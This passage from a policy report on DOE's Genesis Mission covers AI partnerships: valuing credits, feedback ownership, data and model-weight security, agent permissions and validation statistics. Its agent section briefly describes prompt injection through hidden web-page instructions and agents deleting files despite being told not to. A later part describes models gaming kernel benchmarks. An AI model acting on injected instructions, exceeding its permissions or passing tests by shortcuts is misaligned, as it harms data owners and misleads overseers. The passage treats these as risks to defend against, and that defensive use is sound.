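| Saved, if researchers could have bought the same service for 25% less | $120 million × 0.75 | $90 million |

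A government that reports $200 million is reporting the amount promised. The $120 million is a better measure of what reached researchers, and the $90 million is closest to what the gift was worth to them, assuming they would have bought the service.

Valuation also affects who pays for a project. According to the Department of Energy (DOE), a funded company must cover at least 20% of the cost of its own part of the research, or 50% of a project's total cost for commercial demonstrations. In-kind contributions count toward this share. If a company's part costs $1 million, it owes $200,000, but in this example, paying with credits valued at list price would cost it only $80,000. The sample agreement refers to federal cost principles but sets no price for AI credits, so the team should get DOE's written agreement on a price before the first milestone, which is the deadline for agreeing on different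 cost-share rules.

An agreement is safer if it promises a number of tokens as well as a dollar value of credits. If a company halves its prices, $1 million of credits buys twice as many tokens, while a promised number of tokens stays the same. The agreement should also state when the credits expire, which models they cover, any limit on daily use, and whether unused credits can go to another team.

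### When a company learns from a laboratory's scientists

Expert feedback could be worth more to a frontier developer than the money from these awards, which is probably not the main attraction. DOE expects the companies on a team to receive a combined maximum of about 20% of the requested budget, or $150,000 of a $750,000 Phase I award.

Suppose chemists at a national laboratory use a developer's commercial model for nine months and write 4,000 corrections, each explaining why an answer was wrong. At half an hour per correction and $150 an hour, the work costs the public $300,000. The developer then trains its next model on the corrections and sells that model to its customers, including the laboratory.

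The data-use template gives only a partial answer. If the developer is an outside service provider, the partners may use its service only if it has controls to prevent the developer from training on what the chemists type. If the developer is a partner in the project, the laboratory owns the corrections its staff wrote, and the developer may use them for the project and for internal, non-commercial research. Commercial use requires "prior coordination between the Parties", which could mean that the laboratory may refuse or only that the developer must discuss it with the laboratory first.

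The template also leaves unclear who would own the improved model. Its definition of project material includes models "created, used or improved" under the agreement, while a partner's existing models remain its own. A new version of a commercial product could fit either description. Few developers would risk giving a laboratory a share in their main product, so the contract should state that the developer keeps ownership of the product and specify what the laboratory gets in return.

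Four simple clauses would have very different results:

| Clause | Developer gets | Laboratory gets | Rival developers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on feedback | No lasting improvement to its product | Full control of the corrections | Nothing, unless the laboratory shares them |
| Free training | A better product | The better product at the usual price | Nothing |
| Training in return for payment | A better product | Money, credits or a lower price | Nothing |
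| Training, with the corrections published later | A better product and a head start | A choice of better products | The same corrections after a delay |

If the laboratory chooses payment, $300,000 is a sensible minimum because it covers the chemists' time. Credits with a list price of $300,000 would cost the developer only $120,000 if supplying them again costs 40% of list price. The laboratory should therefore ask for more credits, or for cash if the type of agreement permits it.

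When feedback contains nothing sensitive, publishing it after a delay is usually the best use of public money. The developer still has a reason to take part because it can train on the feedback first, and the laboratory avoids favoring one supplier over the rest. A one-year delay would be a reasonable starting point for negotiation. Confidential feedback calls for the ban on training, because a model trained on it might reproduce an unpublished result for other users. Whichever clause the partners choose should also keep the measurements reserved for validation out of the feedback.

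## Securing shared data, models and machines

A contract can require partners to protect what they share, but someone still has to set up the accounts, networks and alarms. Teams usually do this in a fixed order because each step depends on the one before. For example, a team needs to know which data is sensitive before it can decide how to separate its networks.

### What the executive order requires and what DOE has done

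Three clauses of Executive Order 14363 set the Genesis Mission's main security duties, according to the Federal Register. Section 3(b) sets a general duty to run the Platform securely. Section 5(c)(iii) requires DOE to apply "uniform and stringent" access and cybersecurity rules to outside collaborators who use the Mission's datasets, models or computers, and to make them comply with privacy and export law. Section 5(c)(iv) calls for the highest standards of vetting for everyone who seeks access.

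None of these clauses has a deadline. A related clause gave DOE until 24 March 2026 to plan how to bring in datasets from universities, companies and other agencies, with cybersecurity measures matched to the risk. DOE does not seem to have published that plan. Two months after the deadline, a co-leader of the Mission's data team still listed security standards, data-use agreements and a cybersecurity framework among the challenges ahead (Grisham, 2026, in *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security*).

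The most detailed public guidance is the Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, which gives award teams 12 minimum rules. These are practical, but each institution's own requirements still apply, so a university and a laboratory on the same team may follow different rules. This falls short of the "uniform" standards in the order.

Many of the access rules take effect in the American Science Cloud. ESnet, the network that links the laboratories, describes this cloud as the Platform's layer for open science (*Q&A*, 2026). The cloud's developers plan separate protected areas, called enclaves, for data of different sensitivity. Each data provider would control who can use its data and where the data can go (American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A*).

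DOE is opening the American Science Cloud slowly. In May 2026, only people from DOE laboratories who were on an approved list could log in, according to *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026). GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reports that the first awards give 342 organisations access, but the Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* still limited use this autumn to Phase I teams with approval for its language-model gateway. The slow opening frustrates teams on nine-month awards, but it lets DOE look for faults while the Cloud has few users.

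*The Genesis Mission has a security problem* (Lee, 2026) argues that DOE is connecting its machines faster than it is securing them. Laboratories designed their supercomputers' security for a small group of vetted users on isolated systems, but the Mission adds cloud services, companies and AI agents. Lee works for a security contractor that could profit from more spending on the problem, but Grisham's list of unfinished work supports much of the argument.

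### Listing what to protect and from whom

The team first lists its datasets, model weights, machines and login credentials, and names an owner for each. Teams can easily overlook the copies that AI systems create. For example, a log that records every prompt may contain much of a confidential dataset. DOE tells teams to consider everything a system can access, including uploaded files, stored memory, logs and the output of other tools.

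Each entry should also name the likely threat. A criminal gang may want to lock up data for ransom, while a foreign intelligence service may want to copy it without anyone noticing. Encryption can protect the data on a stolen disk, but it does little against an employee who has permission to read the files.

One entry for each dataset, model and machine is usually enough detail to record. Listing every file could take months, while a single entry for a whole project would hide the few items that matter most. The Genesis Mission's data cards are a starting point, since the Department of Energy (DOE) wants one for every dataset, whatever its sensitivity (DOE's *Transformational AI and Data*). Each card describes where the data came from and how to get access to it. For sensitive work, the team should check that the description does not reveal the result.

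If someone later finds a copy of restricted data that was not on the list, the team should assume that there are others.

### Sorting data and models into tiers

Grisham says the Mission's data system will have green, yellow and red "security fabrics" but does not define the colours. A partnership that needs rules now could use four tiers:

| Tier | Example | Who may use it | Where it may go |
|---|---|---|---|
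| Open | Published measurements | Anyone | Anywhere |
| Confidential | Unpublished results or a company's trade secrets | Named project members | Approved machines at partner institutions |
| Controlled | Technical drawings under export control | People whom the owner and their own institution have approved | An enclave that meets federal standards |
| Classified | Nuclear weapons data | People with a clearance and a need to know | A closed government network |

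The controlled tier includes controlled unclassified information, which the University of Utah's *Secured Research Computing Standards* defines as sensitive federal information that needs protection but is not classified. This information is expensive to handle, and the usual federal standard has 110 security controls, according to Colorado State University's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*. A university can build a certified enclave for such data, as the San Diego Supercomputer Center has done (SDSC, 2025), but a small department would do better to use someone else's.

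A national laboratory's machines may not be suitable for sensitive data. Idaho National Laboratory's *INL-HPC User Policy* bars controlled unclassified information from its supercomputers until the laboratory has put the required standards in place. Berkeley Lab's *Cloud Provider Terms of Service* bars controlled unclassified information, personal information, and any data covered by a nondisclosure agreement or a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) from the laboratory's gateway to commercial AI models. A company that signs a CRADA with a laboratory should therefore ask which AI services the laboratory's scientists can use on the company's data.

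Datasets that are harmless on their own can become sensitive when combined, which Grisham calls the "mosaic" effect. A list of shipments and a list of reactor shutdowns might each be safe to publish, but together they could reveal when a site holds fresh fuel. Someone should therefore review the data's tier whenever a team merges datasets.

A trained model should start in the same tier as the most sensitive data used to train it. The team can move it to a lower tier after testing whether it reproduces that data. DOE similarly warns that a summary or program generated from controlled data may need the same protection as the data.

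Borderline material is the hardest to assign to a tier. A tier that is too strict keeps out scientists who could have used the material, and one that is too loose may expose it permanently. The sorting has failed if nearly everything ends up in the strictest tiers, or if researchers start emailing files to get around the rules.

### Vetting people and institutions

The partners can vet people centrally or let each project leader vet them. The American Science Cloud does both. A project must first win a Genesis award. Each person then applies for an account. The Cloud's staff review the application, and the project's leader decides whether the person can join (American Science Cloud's *Getting Started*).

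Project leaders know who is working for them, but they want the work to start and cannot easily check a person's foreign ties. The Cloud's published instructions mention no background or nationality check. DOE or a laboratory may make such checks at another stage, but DOE has not publicly explained how account review meets the highest standards of vetting, which the order requires.

Partners also disagree about whom to check. DOE's data-use template treats anyone who is not a US citizen as a foreign national. The University of Kentucky's *UK Data Security Compliance Program Policy* instead uses the category "covered person", which depends on ties to countries of concern, such as living there or being under their control. A French researcher in Kentucky might need approval under the first rule but would not normally be a covered person under the second. A joint project should use one definition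 for each tier, so that nobody gains access through the partner with the weaker rule.

Institutions need vetting as well. A partner that handles controlled data should show that its enclave has passed an outside assessment, because a signed promise is weak evidence that the controls work.

Thorough vetting takes time, so newcomers should start on open data while they wait. Teams should also plan how to remove access when people leave. At several DOE laboratories, scientists log in to the Cloud through their employer, so their access should end when the laboratory closes their account. People from universities generally need a separate Cloud account, which someone may have to close manually. If a student's account is still active six months after they left, that is good evidence that vetting has become a formality.

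### Separating networks and logins

The strongest separation is a closed network like the one Venado uses for classified work, where every update and file must enter through a controlled transfer. Separate enclaves on shared hardware cost less and are easier to use, but one configuration error can connect them.

Some collaborations can avoid copying data. Internet2's *Three Cloud Providers Plus a Path to Managing Them Together* describes Google's "clean rooms", in which several organisations analyse combined data without moving it. The software checks each query against rules on what information may leave the clean room. This works well for totals and averages, but less well for a scientist who needs to examine individual readings for signs of a faulty instrument.

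Separating data matters less if one login opens everything. The American Science Cloud is replacing dozens of separate login systems with a common one. This spares scientists much frustration and makes it easier to close an account everywhere at once, but it also makes each stolen login more valuable to an attacker. Bard (2026), in *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)*, describes shared identity as difficult and attributes much of the difficulty to policy and governance rather than technology. Lee calls it an almost entirely unsolved problem in federal supercomputing, which seems too strong now that the Cloud has a working system.

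This matters more as a partnership grows. If each institution has an independent 2% chance of a breach every year, the illustrative risk used earlier, the chance of at least one breach in a given year is 18% for 10 institutions, 76% for 70, and 99.9% for 342, the number in the July awards.

Breaches may not be independent, because institutions share suppliers and an attacker who breaks into one institution can use its trusted link to reach another. Suppose each institution has a 1% chance of its own breach, plus a 1% chance that attackers take over a login service they all use. Each institution's total risk is still about 2%. Among 70 institutions, the chance of at least one breach is 51%, compared with 76% if the risks were independent. But the chance that all 70 are breached in the same year rises from practically zero to 1%.

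Tiers limit the damage from a breach. If only four of the 70 institutions hold restricted data, the original assumptions give an 8% chance of a breach in at least one of them, and stronger controls that halved each institution's risk would reduce this to 4%. Neither measure protects against a compromise of the shared login service if that service also gives access to the restricted tier. The restricted tier should therefore have its own credentials, even though scientists will dislike logging in twice.

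The team should regularly try to cross the boundaries it has set, for example by using an ordinary account to open a restricted file. If an attempt succeeds, the system isn't enforcing the planned separation. Frequent requests to move files by hand are a less serious warning sign, and suggest that the boundary is in the wrong place.

### Protecting model weights

A developer can let scientists use its model through a gateway or install the weights on a partner's machine, as OpenAI did on Venado. A gateway sends the scientists' questions and data to the developer, while installing the weights gives attackers another copy to steal.

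The research organisation RAND published a scale for judging this protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels describe the strongest attackers that a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal groups and insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable organisations, such as major intelligence agencies;
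5. those agencies' highest-priority operations.

The scale measures the strength of protection rather than the harm a theft would cause, so the partners have to decide which level each model needs. A small model trained on published crystal structures might need only level 2. An unreleased frontier model is a target for foreign governments and needs at least level 4. The weights are only as safe as their least protected copy. If a developer operates at level 4 and sends its weights to a university at level 2, an attacker can steal them from the university.

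Limiting outgoing traffic is a relatively cheap way to make theft harder. DOE calls blocking unexpected outbound connections one of the most effective protections against data theft. A model with a trillion weights (learned numbers), each stored in one byte, fills a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is not unusual for a research network. At 10 megabits a second, the copy would take more than nine days, giving the monitoring team time to notice. Compressing the weights would shorten both times. The 10-megabit limit should apply only to machines that store weights, because elsewhere it would cripple transfers of experimental data.

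Obvious warning signs include a steady outflow of data from those machines and a disagreement between the developer and the laboratory about how many copies exist.

### Four ways to make developers comply

Knowing the right level does not make a company reach it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes, including some for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and interviewed experts. The report from RAND compares four approaches:

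| Approach | Who takes part | Strongest penalty | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Loss of certification | Medium to low | Low |
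| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | None | Low | Low |

Enforced standards would need a new law and a regulator able to inspect companies and test their defences. Authorisation would extend an existing programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Under industry certification, companies would write the rules and outside auditors would check compliance. Under a voluntary approach, the government would share intelligence and offer services such as staff vetting and test attacks, but companies would choose their own practices.

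The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since none of the four approaches has yet been tried in this form on frontier developers, but their main reasoning is convincing. A voluntary scheme that demands too much will drive companies away, while a compulsory one can set a higher standard but costs more to meet.

For a research partnership, authorisation is the most practical choice. DOE controls data and laboratories that developers want to use, so it can set security conditions for access without waiting for Congress. It could start by requiring a security level for each tier and an outside assessment to confirm it. But DOE also depends on donated models and computing, so it may hesitate to turn away a large donor. Authorisation also might not cover copies of the same weights that the company keeps for its commercial customers, which only the enforced standards would reliably cover.

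### Limiting and logging what AI agents may do

An AI agent that can read files, run programs and contact other systems may cause harm without an outside attacker, as the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. DOE's guidance starts from the principle that a written instruction to a model is not a security control. An agent told never to delete files may still delete them, so the operating system has to block the command.

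DOE advises teams to start with read-only agents and add permissions as the task requires. An agent should have its own account, because a scientist's account may give it access to far more than the task needs, and sharing an account makes it hard to tell later who did what. A person must approve actions such as deleting data, sending email, starting an expensive computing job or changing equipment settings.

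Agents are especially risky when they can read private data, take in material from outside and send messages out. Hidden instructions in a web page could then direct the agent to send the private data to an attacker. DOE tells teams either to remove one of these abilities or to put a person or an enforced control between them. For instance, an agent that summarises unpublished alloy data could search a stored copy of the scientific literature instead of the open web.

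AI agents that operate equipment need limits they cannot change. At an accelerator, for example, hardware should shut off the beam if it strays, whatever the agent recommends. DOE also wants new workflows to run in simulation first, with an operator able to take over at any time.

The main drawback of these limits is that they slow work down. If people have to approve every step, the agent saves little time, and DOE warns that reviewers who receive too many requests stop reading them. A reviewer who approves hundreds of requests in a row within seconds is no longer checking them. It is better to tighten an agent's permissions so that fewer actions need approval. Logs can also go unread, so one person should be responsible for reading them and following up on blocked actions.

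The American Science Cloud can still set these rules before most of its users have agents. Its model gateway already offers a basic tool for building agents, but larger automated workflows were "planned but not yet active" in late October 2026, according to the cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*.

### Checking suppliers

Scientific AI depends heavily on free software that volunteers and companies maintain. Lee's main worry about this software is that an attacker could alter a popular container, a package that holds a program with everything it needs to run. Several laboratories might then install the altered container on their supercomputers before anyone noticed.

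DOE tells teams to record where each tool came from, keep to a fixed version and review the tool again before updating it. Teams should also check the digital signature or checksum of any model weights they download and prefer file formats that cannot run hidden code. Keeping to a fixed version also delays security fixes, so teams need a fast way to make urgent updates.

The tools used to test AI models also need checking. Promptfoo, a popular program that tests AI models by attacking them, sends usage data to its maker by default and can use an outside service to write its attacks. OpenAI bought it in 2026, and DOE suggests that teams evaluating OpenAI's models add an independent tool. ExecutiveGov reports that DOE also has a testbed where electric utilities and their suppliers can upload AI models and see whether an attack makes them fail or reveal confidential data.

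The partners must decide whether to limit scientists to a short list of approved suppliers or give them more choice. A short list is easier to check, but one compromised product can then affect everyone. A sensible middle course is a short list for the controlled tier and more choice for open work. When a scan finds unlisted software on a restricted machine, the team should find out how it got there before deciding whether to allow it.

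### Rehearsing a breach

If an incident occurs, DOE instructs the team to stop the workflow from outside the AI system, prevent further actions, cancel any exposed credentials, preserve the evidence and report the event. The team must not restart the workflow until someone has reviewed the cause and the repair.

The instructions are weaker on coordination between institutions, because they require each team to notify its own institution's security office but don't assign anyone to warn the other partners. Lee complains that shared systems like this often lack clear lines of responsibility. Ryan Adamson of Oak Ridge, the American Science Cloud's chief information security officer, would be a natural person to coordinate a response. The partners still need to agree whether he or each site can cut off a suspect account.

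A rehearsal should test that authority. In one scenario, the university discovers at 6 p.m. on a Friday that someone has stolen a student's password. The team measures how long it takes to block the account at every site, identify the files it opened and tell the data's owner. It also checks whether access tokens issued before the block still work, because on some systems these temporary digital passes stay valid after the password has changed.

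Central authority to cut off access allows the fastest response but lets one false alarm stop everyone's research. Leaving the decision to each site avoids that but gives an intruder more time. For restricted data, a delay is usually worse than losing a weekend of computing to a false alarm. A rehearsal in which everyone follows the plan perfectly was probably too easy. If, during a rehearsal, nobody can reach the person authorized to cut off access, the partners have found a serious fault before a real incident.

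### Following one restricted dataset

Suppose a national laboratory has 2,000 measurements of how reactor alloys swell under radiation. A fuel company supplied half the samples under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) and considers the results confidential. A university wants to study the measurements, and an AI developer wants to adapt its model to them.

The laboratory first puts the data in the controlled tier and publishes a card that describes it in general terms. It then holds back 300 measurements for a later test of the model. The partners agree on these permissions:

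| Who | May see | May copy | May train a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's data team | All 2,000 measurements | Yes, inside the enclave and its backups | Yes, except on the 300 |
| Three named university researchers | The other 1,700 | Only results that have passed review | Yes, inside the enclave |
| Developer's engineers | Invented records in the same format | The invented records | Yes, on the 1,700, through a job that the laboratory runs |
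| Other scientists | The data card | The data card | No |

The developer's engineers can write and test their software on the invented records without seeing a real measurement. The laboratory then runs the software inside its enclave, where the developer has installed a copy of its model. The adapted weights stay in the enclave. The developer learns the model's overall error but may not use the data in its commercial products. To protect the developer's model, the laboratory's staff may run the original weights but not copy them.

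When the university researchers want to publish a graph, the laboratory checks whether readers could work out the fuel company's results from it. DOE likewise tells Genesis teams to review data before sharing it outside the collaboration and to plan time for the review (Department of Energy). If the partners later want to release the adapted model, they need the fuel company's permission, because restrictions on data can also limit the use of products made from it. They should also test whether someone could extract individual measurements from the model.

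The most likely failure is an ordinary mistake, such as a researcher typing 50 measurements into a commercial chatbot to get help with a calculation. The enclave should block copying and pasting to outside services, but it cannot stop someone from photographing a screen. Training and a convenient approved model inside the enclave would probably prevent more leaks than a stricter warning.

### Open science and restriction

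Every restriction in this example makes it harder for another scientist to check the work. Openness also lets people use data in ways its owners never considered, and the public has usually paid for the data already. Smaller universities would lose most from heavy restriction, since few can afford a certified enclave. DOE recognises the value of openness and has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative. ModCon, the consortium that builds the Mission's shared models, says it pursues open research because companies are unlikely to supply enough of it.

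The main argument for restricting data is that publication, like theft, cannot be undone. A later discovery might make a dataset that seems harmless dangerous, and AI makes it easier to combine many such datasets. Companies will also withhold their best data if they expect a partner to publish it.

DOE's approach lets scientists find data widely while each laboratory or programme keeps control of its own data (Department of Energy's *Data Management*). Federal News Network's *Genesis Mission won't eliminate data boundaries* (2026) similarly distinguishes expanded access from unrestricted access. This is a reasonable compromise, although scientists gain little from finding a dataset if its owner takes a year to answer their request for access.

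Most basic science should start in the open tier, and anyone who wants to restrict it should have to name the harm they expect. Each restriction should have a review date, because it can easily stay in place just because nobody reconsiders it. Anyone who wants to publish data that could help someone build a weapon should have to justify publishing it. Model weights need more caution than the individual datasets used to train the model, since a model can combine what it has learned from all of them. Publishing the test results and methods without the weights would let other scientists examine some of the work, but they could not fully check it without access to the model.

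## Checking that AI results are scientifically sound

Scientists with full access to a model still need a way to decide whether its answers are right. The national laboratories have long had one for ordinary computer simulations. They check that the code solves its equations correctly (verification), check that the equations match reality (validation), and estimate how wrong the answer may be (uncertainty quantification).

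The weapons laboratories depend on this practice because the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. According to slides from NNSA, the DOE agency responsible for the weapons, confidence in them now has to rest on simulations that scientists validate against data from the old tests and against smaller, focused experiments.

A conventional simulation of reactor cladding solves equations for how radiation knocks atoms out of place and how the gaps they leave gather into tiny voids, which make the metal swell. Engineers verify the code by running it on a simplified problem with a known exact answer. They also divide the simulated metal into smaller and smaller cells and check that the error shrinks at the expected rate. To validate the equations, they irradiate real samples and measure them. They then vary the inputs they don't know exactly, such as the temperature inside the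 reactor, and see how far the prediction moves. That gives a range, such as 1% swelling plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. (All the cladding figures in this section are illustrative.)

Verification comes first because two errors can cancel. A simulation with a bug that adds swelling and an equation that leaves some out might match every sample at 400°C but be badly wrong at 500°C. Validation is usually harder, though. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a two-year roadmap for automated research, argues that a simulation is a poor substitute for an experiment in the physical sciences, where only measurement can establish whether a result is correct.

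### Where AI models strain the practice

AI has spread through science faster than the practices for checking its results. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about models that learn or speed up physical simulations. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about fundamental physics in *VERaiPHY* and are preparing a series of articles to set statistical standards.

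A neural network trained directly on swelling measurements contains no equation for swelling, so engineers have no exact solution to compare it with. They can still check that the software runs as designed and that its output obeys known physics, such as predicting no radiation swelling for an unirradiated sample. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong about every irradiated sample. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that the largest models are too complex for designers to build in statistical guarantees, so scientists have to test them after training. Much of the work therefore moves from verification to validation. Verification is easier when a network only imitates an existing simulation, because the team can compare the two directly, but the network will copy the simulation's mistakes.

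Test data can also leak into training. A laboratory can hold back its own files, but it can't easily tell whether a general-purpose model was trained on a journal article containing the same measurements. Unpublished data is safer, and measurements made after the developer finished training are safer still. Leaks can be indirect too. If ten samples came from one casting and the model trained on nine, predicting the tenth is easy. Holding back whole castings, or a whole alloy family, gives a harder and more accurate test.

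A model's error ranges can be just as narrow outside the conditions it was trained on as inside them. If the training samples were held at 300–500°C and an engineer asks about 650°C, the model may return a narrow error range because nothing in training penalised it for giving one there. Inside the tested range, a team can check the error ranges by counting. If a model gives 90% ranges for 300 samples, about 270 of the measured values should fall within them. If only 240 do, the ranges are too narrow. This check gives little evidence about the ranges at 650°C, so the software should flag any request outside the tested conditions.

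Users do seem to want to know how uncertain a model's output is. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports how 11 people check AI models trained on satellite images and similar data. Ten compared the output with high-resolution pictures by eye, nine used field data and eight looked at published benchmark scores. To decide whether to trust an output, they preferred to see its uncertainty displayed. The sample is small, and checking by eye works better for maps than for alloys, because a forester can see that a model has put trees in a lake, but nobody can tell by looking at a figure of 1% that it should be 6%.

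When scientists use a model through a company's gateway, the company may change the model without changing its name. Earlier validation then applies to a version that nobody can run any more. The *Trustworthy Autonomous Science* roadmap recommends recording the model's identity and version, its settings, the prompt and any retrieved documents, the uncertainty estimates, and the chips and software that ran the model. The chips matter because different ones can round numbers differently. Some Genesis teams will build tools to track the history of data, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to Lead AI Research Projects*.

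A record can't restore access to a withdrawn model or reveal a change the supplier didn't announce. A simple way to check for unannounced changes is to send the model the same 50 questions every week and compare the answers. Many models' answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the team should measure that normal variation first.

### What to fix before the project starts

The roadmap's advice is to design checking in from the start, especially once one laboratory's results feed another laboratory's AI agents. Partners can write the main decisions on a single page:

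| Decision | Entry for a cladding model |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing which alloys to irradiate next, at 300–500°C |
| Acceptable error | Within 0.3 percentage points of the measured swelling |
| Unseen data | 300 measurements from castings kept out of training |
| Checker | A materials group that did not build the model |
| Version | Exact weights, settings, software and chips |
| Triggers for retesting | New weights, a hotter reactor, different chips, or two large misses in a month |

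The intended use should determine the rest. If engineers only want to choose the next samples, a wrong prediction wastes one place in a test reactor, and the measurement reveals the mistake. If they want to support a licence application, underestimating the swelling is much worse than overestimating it, so the page should set a stricter limit on underestimates.

Evaluators have to set the acceptable error before they see the results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a limit that the model happens to meet. The limit can determine whether a model passes. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI-written graphics-chip code, cut the allowed error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. Code with an error of one part in 1,000 would have passed under the old limit but not the new one.

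The checker should also hold the unseen data. Each time a developer learns its model's score and adjusts the model, it learns a little about the test, even if it never sees a measurement. After 20 rounds, the score may greatly overstate how good the model is. The checker can limit the number of attempts or keep a final batch of data to use only once.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the partners want to claim that fewer than 1% of a model's predictions fail, meaning that they miss by more than the acceptable error. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at 299 tests. A team that runs 299 tests without a failure can therefore claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 less than 5% of the time.

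If the team allows one failure, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 473. The same calculation gives the numbers for other claims:

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

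The team must choose its column in advance. If it plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then runs 174 more to reach 473, a model with a 1% failure rate has two chances to pass. Its total chance of passing rises to about 7.6%, which is too high for the team to claim 95% confidence.

A good model can easily fail this test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. Planning for 473 tests and allowing one failure raises that chance to 32%. A developer should know these odds before agreeing that a single failure will end the project.

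The tests must also be independent and representative, which is harder to achieve. If 300 measurements come from 30 castings of ten samples each, and samples from one casting nearly always pass or fail together, the team effectively has about 30 independent tests. Thirty passes support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. The sample must also resemble the cases that will come up in future use. A team that tests 299 ordinary steels learns very little about exotic alloys, which may be the reason for using AI.

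Irradiating 299 new samples could cost more than an entire nine-month award. A small project can instead make a weaker claim, that the failure rate is below 5%, which needs only 59 passes. This claim is adequate for choosing experiments but much too weak for setting a reactor's safety limits.

### Waiting for common standards

DOE could save each team from inventing its own procedure for checking results. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships* reported, when DOE launched the Consortium, that its working groups would focus partly on making sure that models are valid and reliable. But DOE's page on the Consortium describes the groups as a way to start partnerships and sets no tests or error limits. The most useful thing the group on building and validating models could produce is probably a dataset reserved for testing for each national challenge,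 held by an organisation that builds no models for that challenge.

Other parts of government may help. The measurement institute NIST signed an MOU with DOE in August 2026, but its first two efforts for the Mission concern drone manufacturing and cyber defence. Other areas are under discussion, and validation would suit NIST well because it already develops evaluation methods and benchmark studies for AI in manufacturing. According to LLNL's *ASC Newsletter Volume 8 Issue 3*, nine academic centres will also work on verification, validation and uncertainty for large simulations, including ones that use machine learning. Such research takes years, so a team starting in 2026 should write its own page and revise it when a standard appears.

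### AlphaEvolve on the Frontier supercomputer

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has applied some of these ideas to software. Google's AlphaEvolve uses the company's Gemini models to rewrite programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a script that runs and scores each new version. AlphaEvolve uses the scores to guide the next round of variants. Google gave the national laboratories early access, and in July 2026 it promised the Mission's award teams access too, as part of $40 million in tokens and cloud credits (Kohli and Narain, 2026, *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*).

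Researchers at Oak Ridge used AlphaEvolve on kernels, the small programs that do the heaviest calculations on a graphics chip. These kernels mix high numerical precision with low precision, which is faster but rounds more coarsely. In the common 16-bit format, for example, 2,048 plus 1 rounds to 2,048, so a running total that grows by 1 each time never gets past 2,048. A programmer, or AlphaEvolve, has to work out which numbers can safely use the faster format.

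The team connected Google's cloud models to Frontier in a loop, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) describe in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The system generated a candidate kernel, compiled it, ran it on Frontier's AMD chips and tested the output against rules for numerical accuracy. Running on the real machine matters because a kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another.

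Oscar Hernandez, a senior computer scientist at Oak Ridge, told MeriTalk that the team's scoring emphasised correctness and encouraged mixed precision. If the score had rewarded speed alone, the quickest way to raise it would have been to round everything, which would have produced wrong answers. Hernandez said that work which could take months, "or even potentially years", had taken "something like days". This is his own estimate, and neither he nor Google's post gives the kernels' speed-up or the number improved. The saving is plausible, because Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve cut its own kernel work from weeks to days and made one important kernel 23% faster. But that claim comes from the company that sells the product, and Google's post quoting Oak Ridge is a sales announcement.

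Oak Ridge still requires rigorous testing and expert review before scientists use the new code. This is sensible because a program can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) warns that on some benchmarks a model can pass by calling an existing fast library instead of writing a kernel. Its own evaluator compiles each kernel, compares the answers with a reference program's on random and unusual inputs, and measures speed only if the answers are right. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that such tests are in general weaker than a mathematical proof that the new code always does the same thing as the old.

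A study with a Berkeley Lab co-author, *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh, 2026), used a system similar to AlphaEvolve to move two functions of Geant4 from ordinary processors to graphics chips. Geant4 simulates particles passing through matter. The researchers combined formal checks with numerical comparisons, physics checks and tests for unsafe use of the chip. When a candidate version failed, the system recorded why and blocked later candidates from repeating the mistake. This raised the share of candidates that passed the required checks from 55% to 90%. The finished functions ran about 14 and 24 times faster than the originals, including the time to move the data.

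Jha and colleagues have measured those gains in two functions but not yet in a full simulation. If a function takes up 5% of a simulation's running time, making it 20 times faster shortens the whole run by less than 5%.

Both projects mainly involve verification. The old program provides a reference answer, so the evaluator can quickly check thousands of candidates against it. But if Geant4's physics is wrong for some material, a perfect translation will be wrong in the same way, and only measurements from a real detector can reveal the error. A partnership that wants to predict a new alloy has no reference program, so it should not expect checking to be as fast.

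### Whether automated experiments can replace human review

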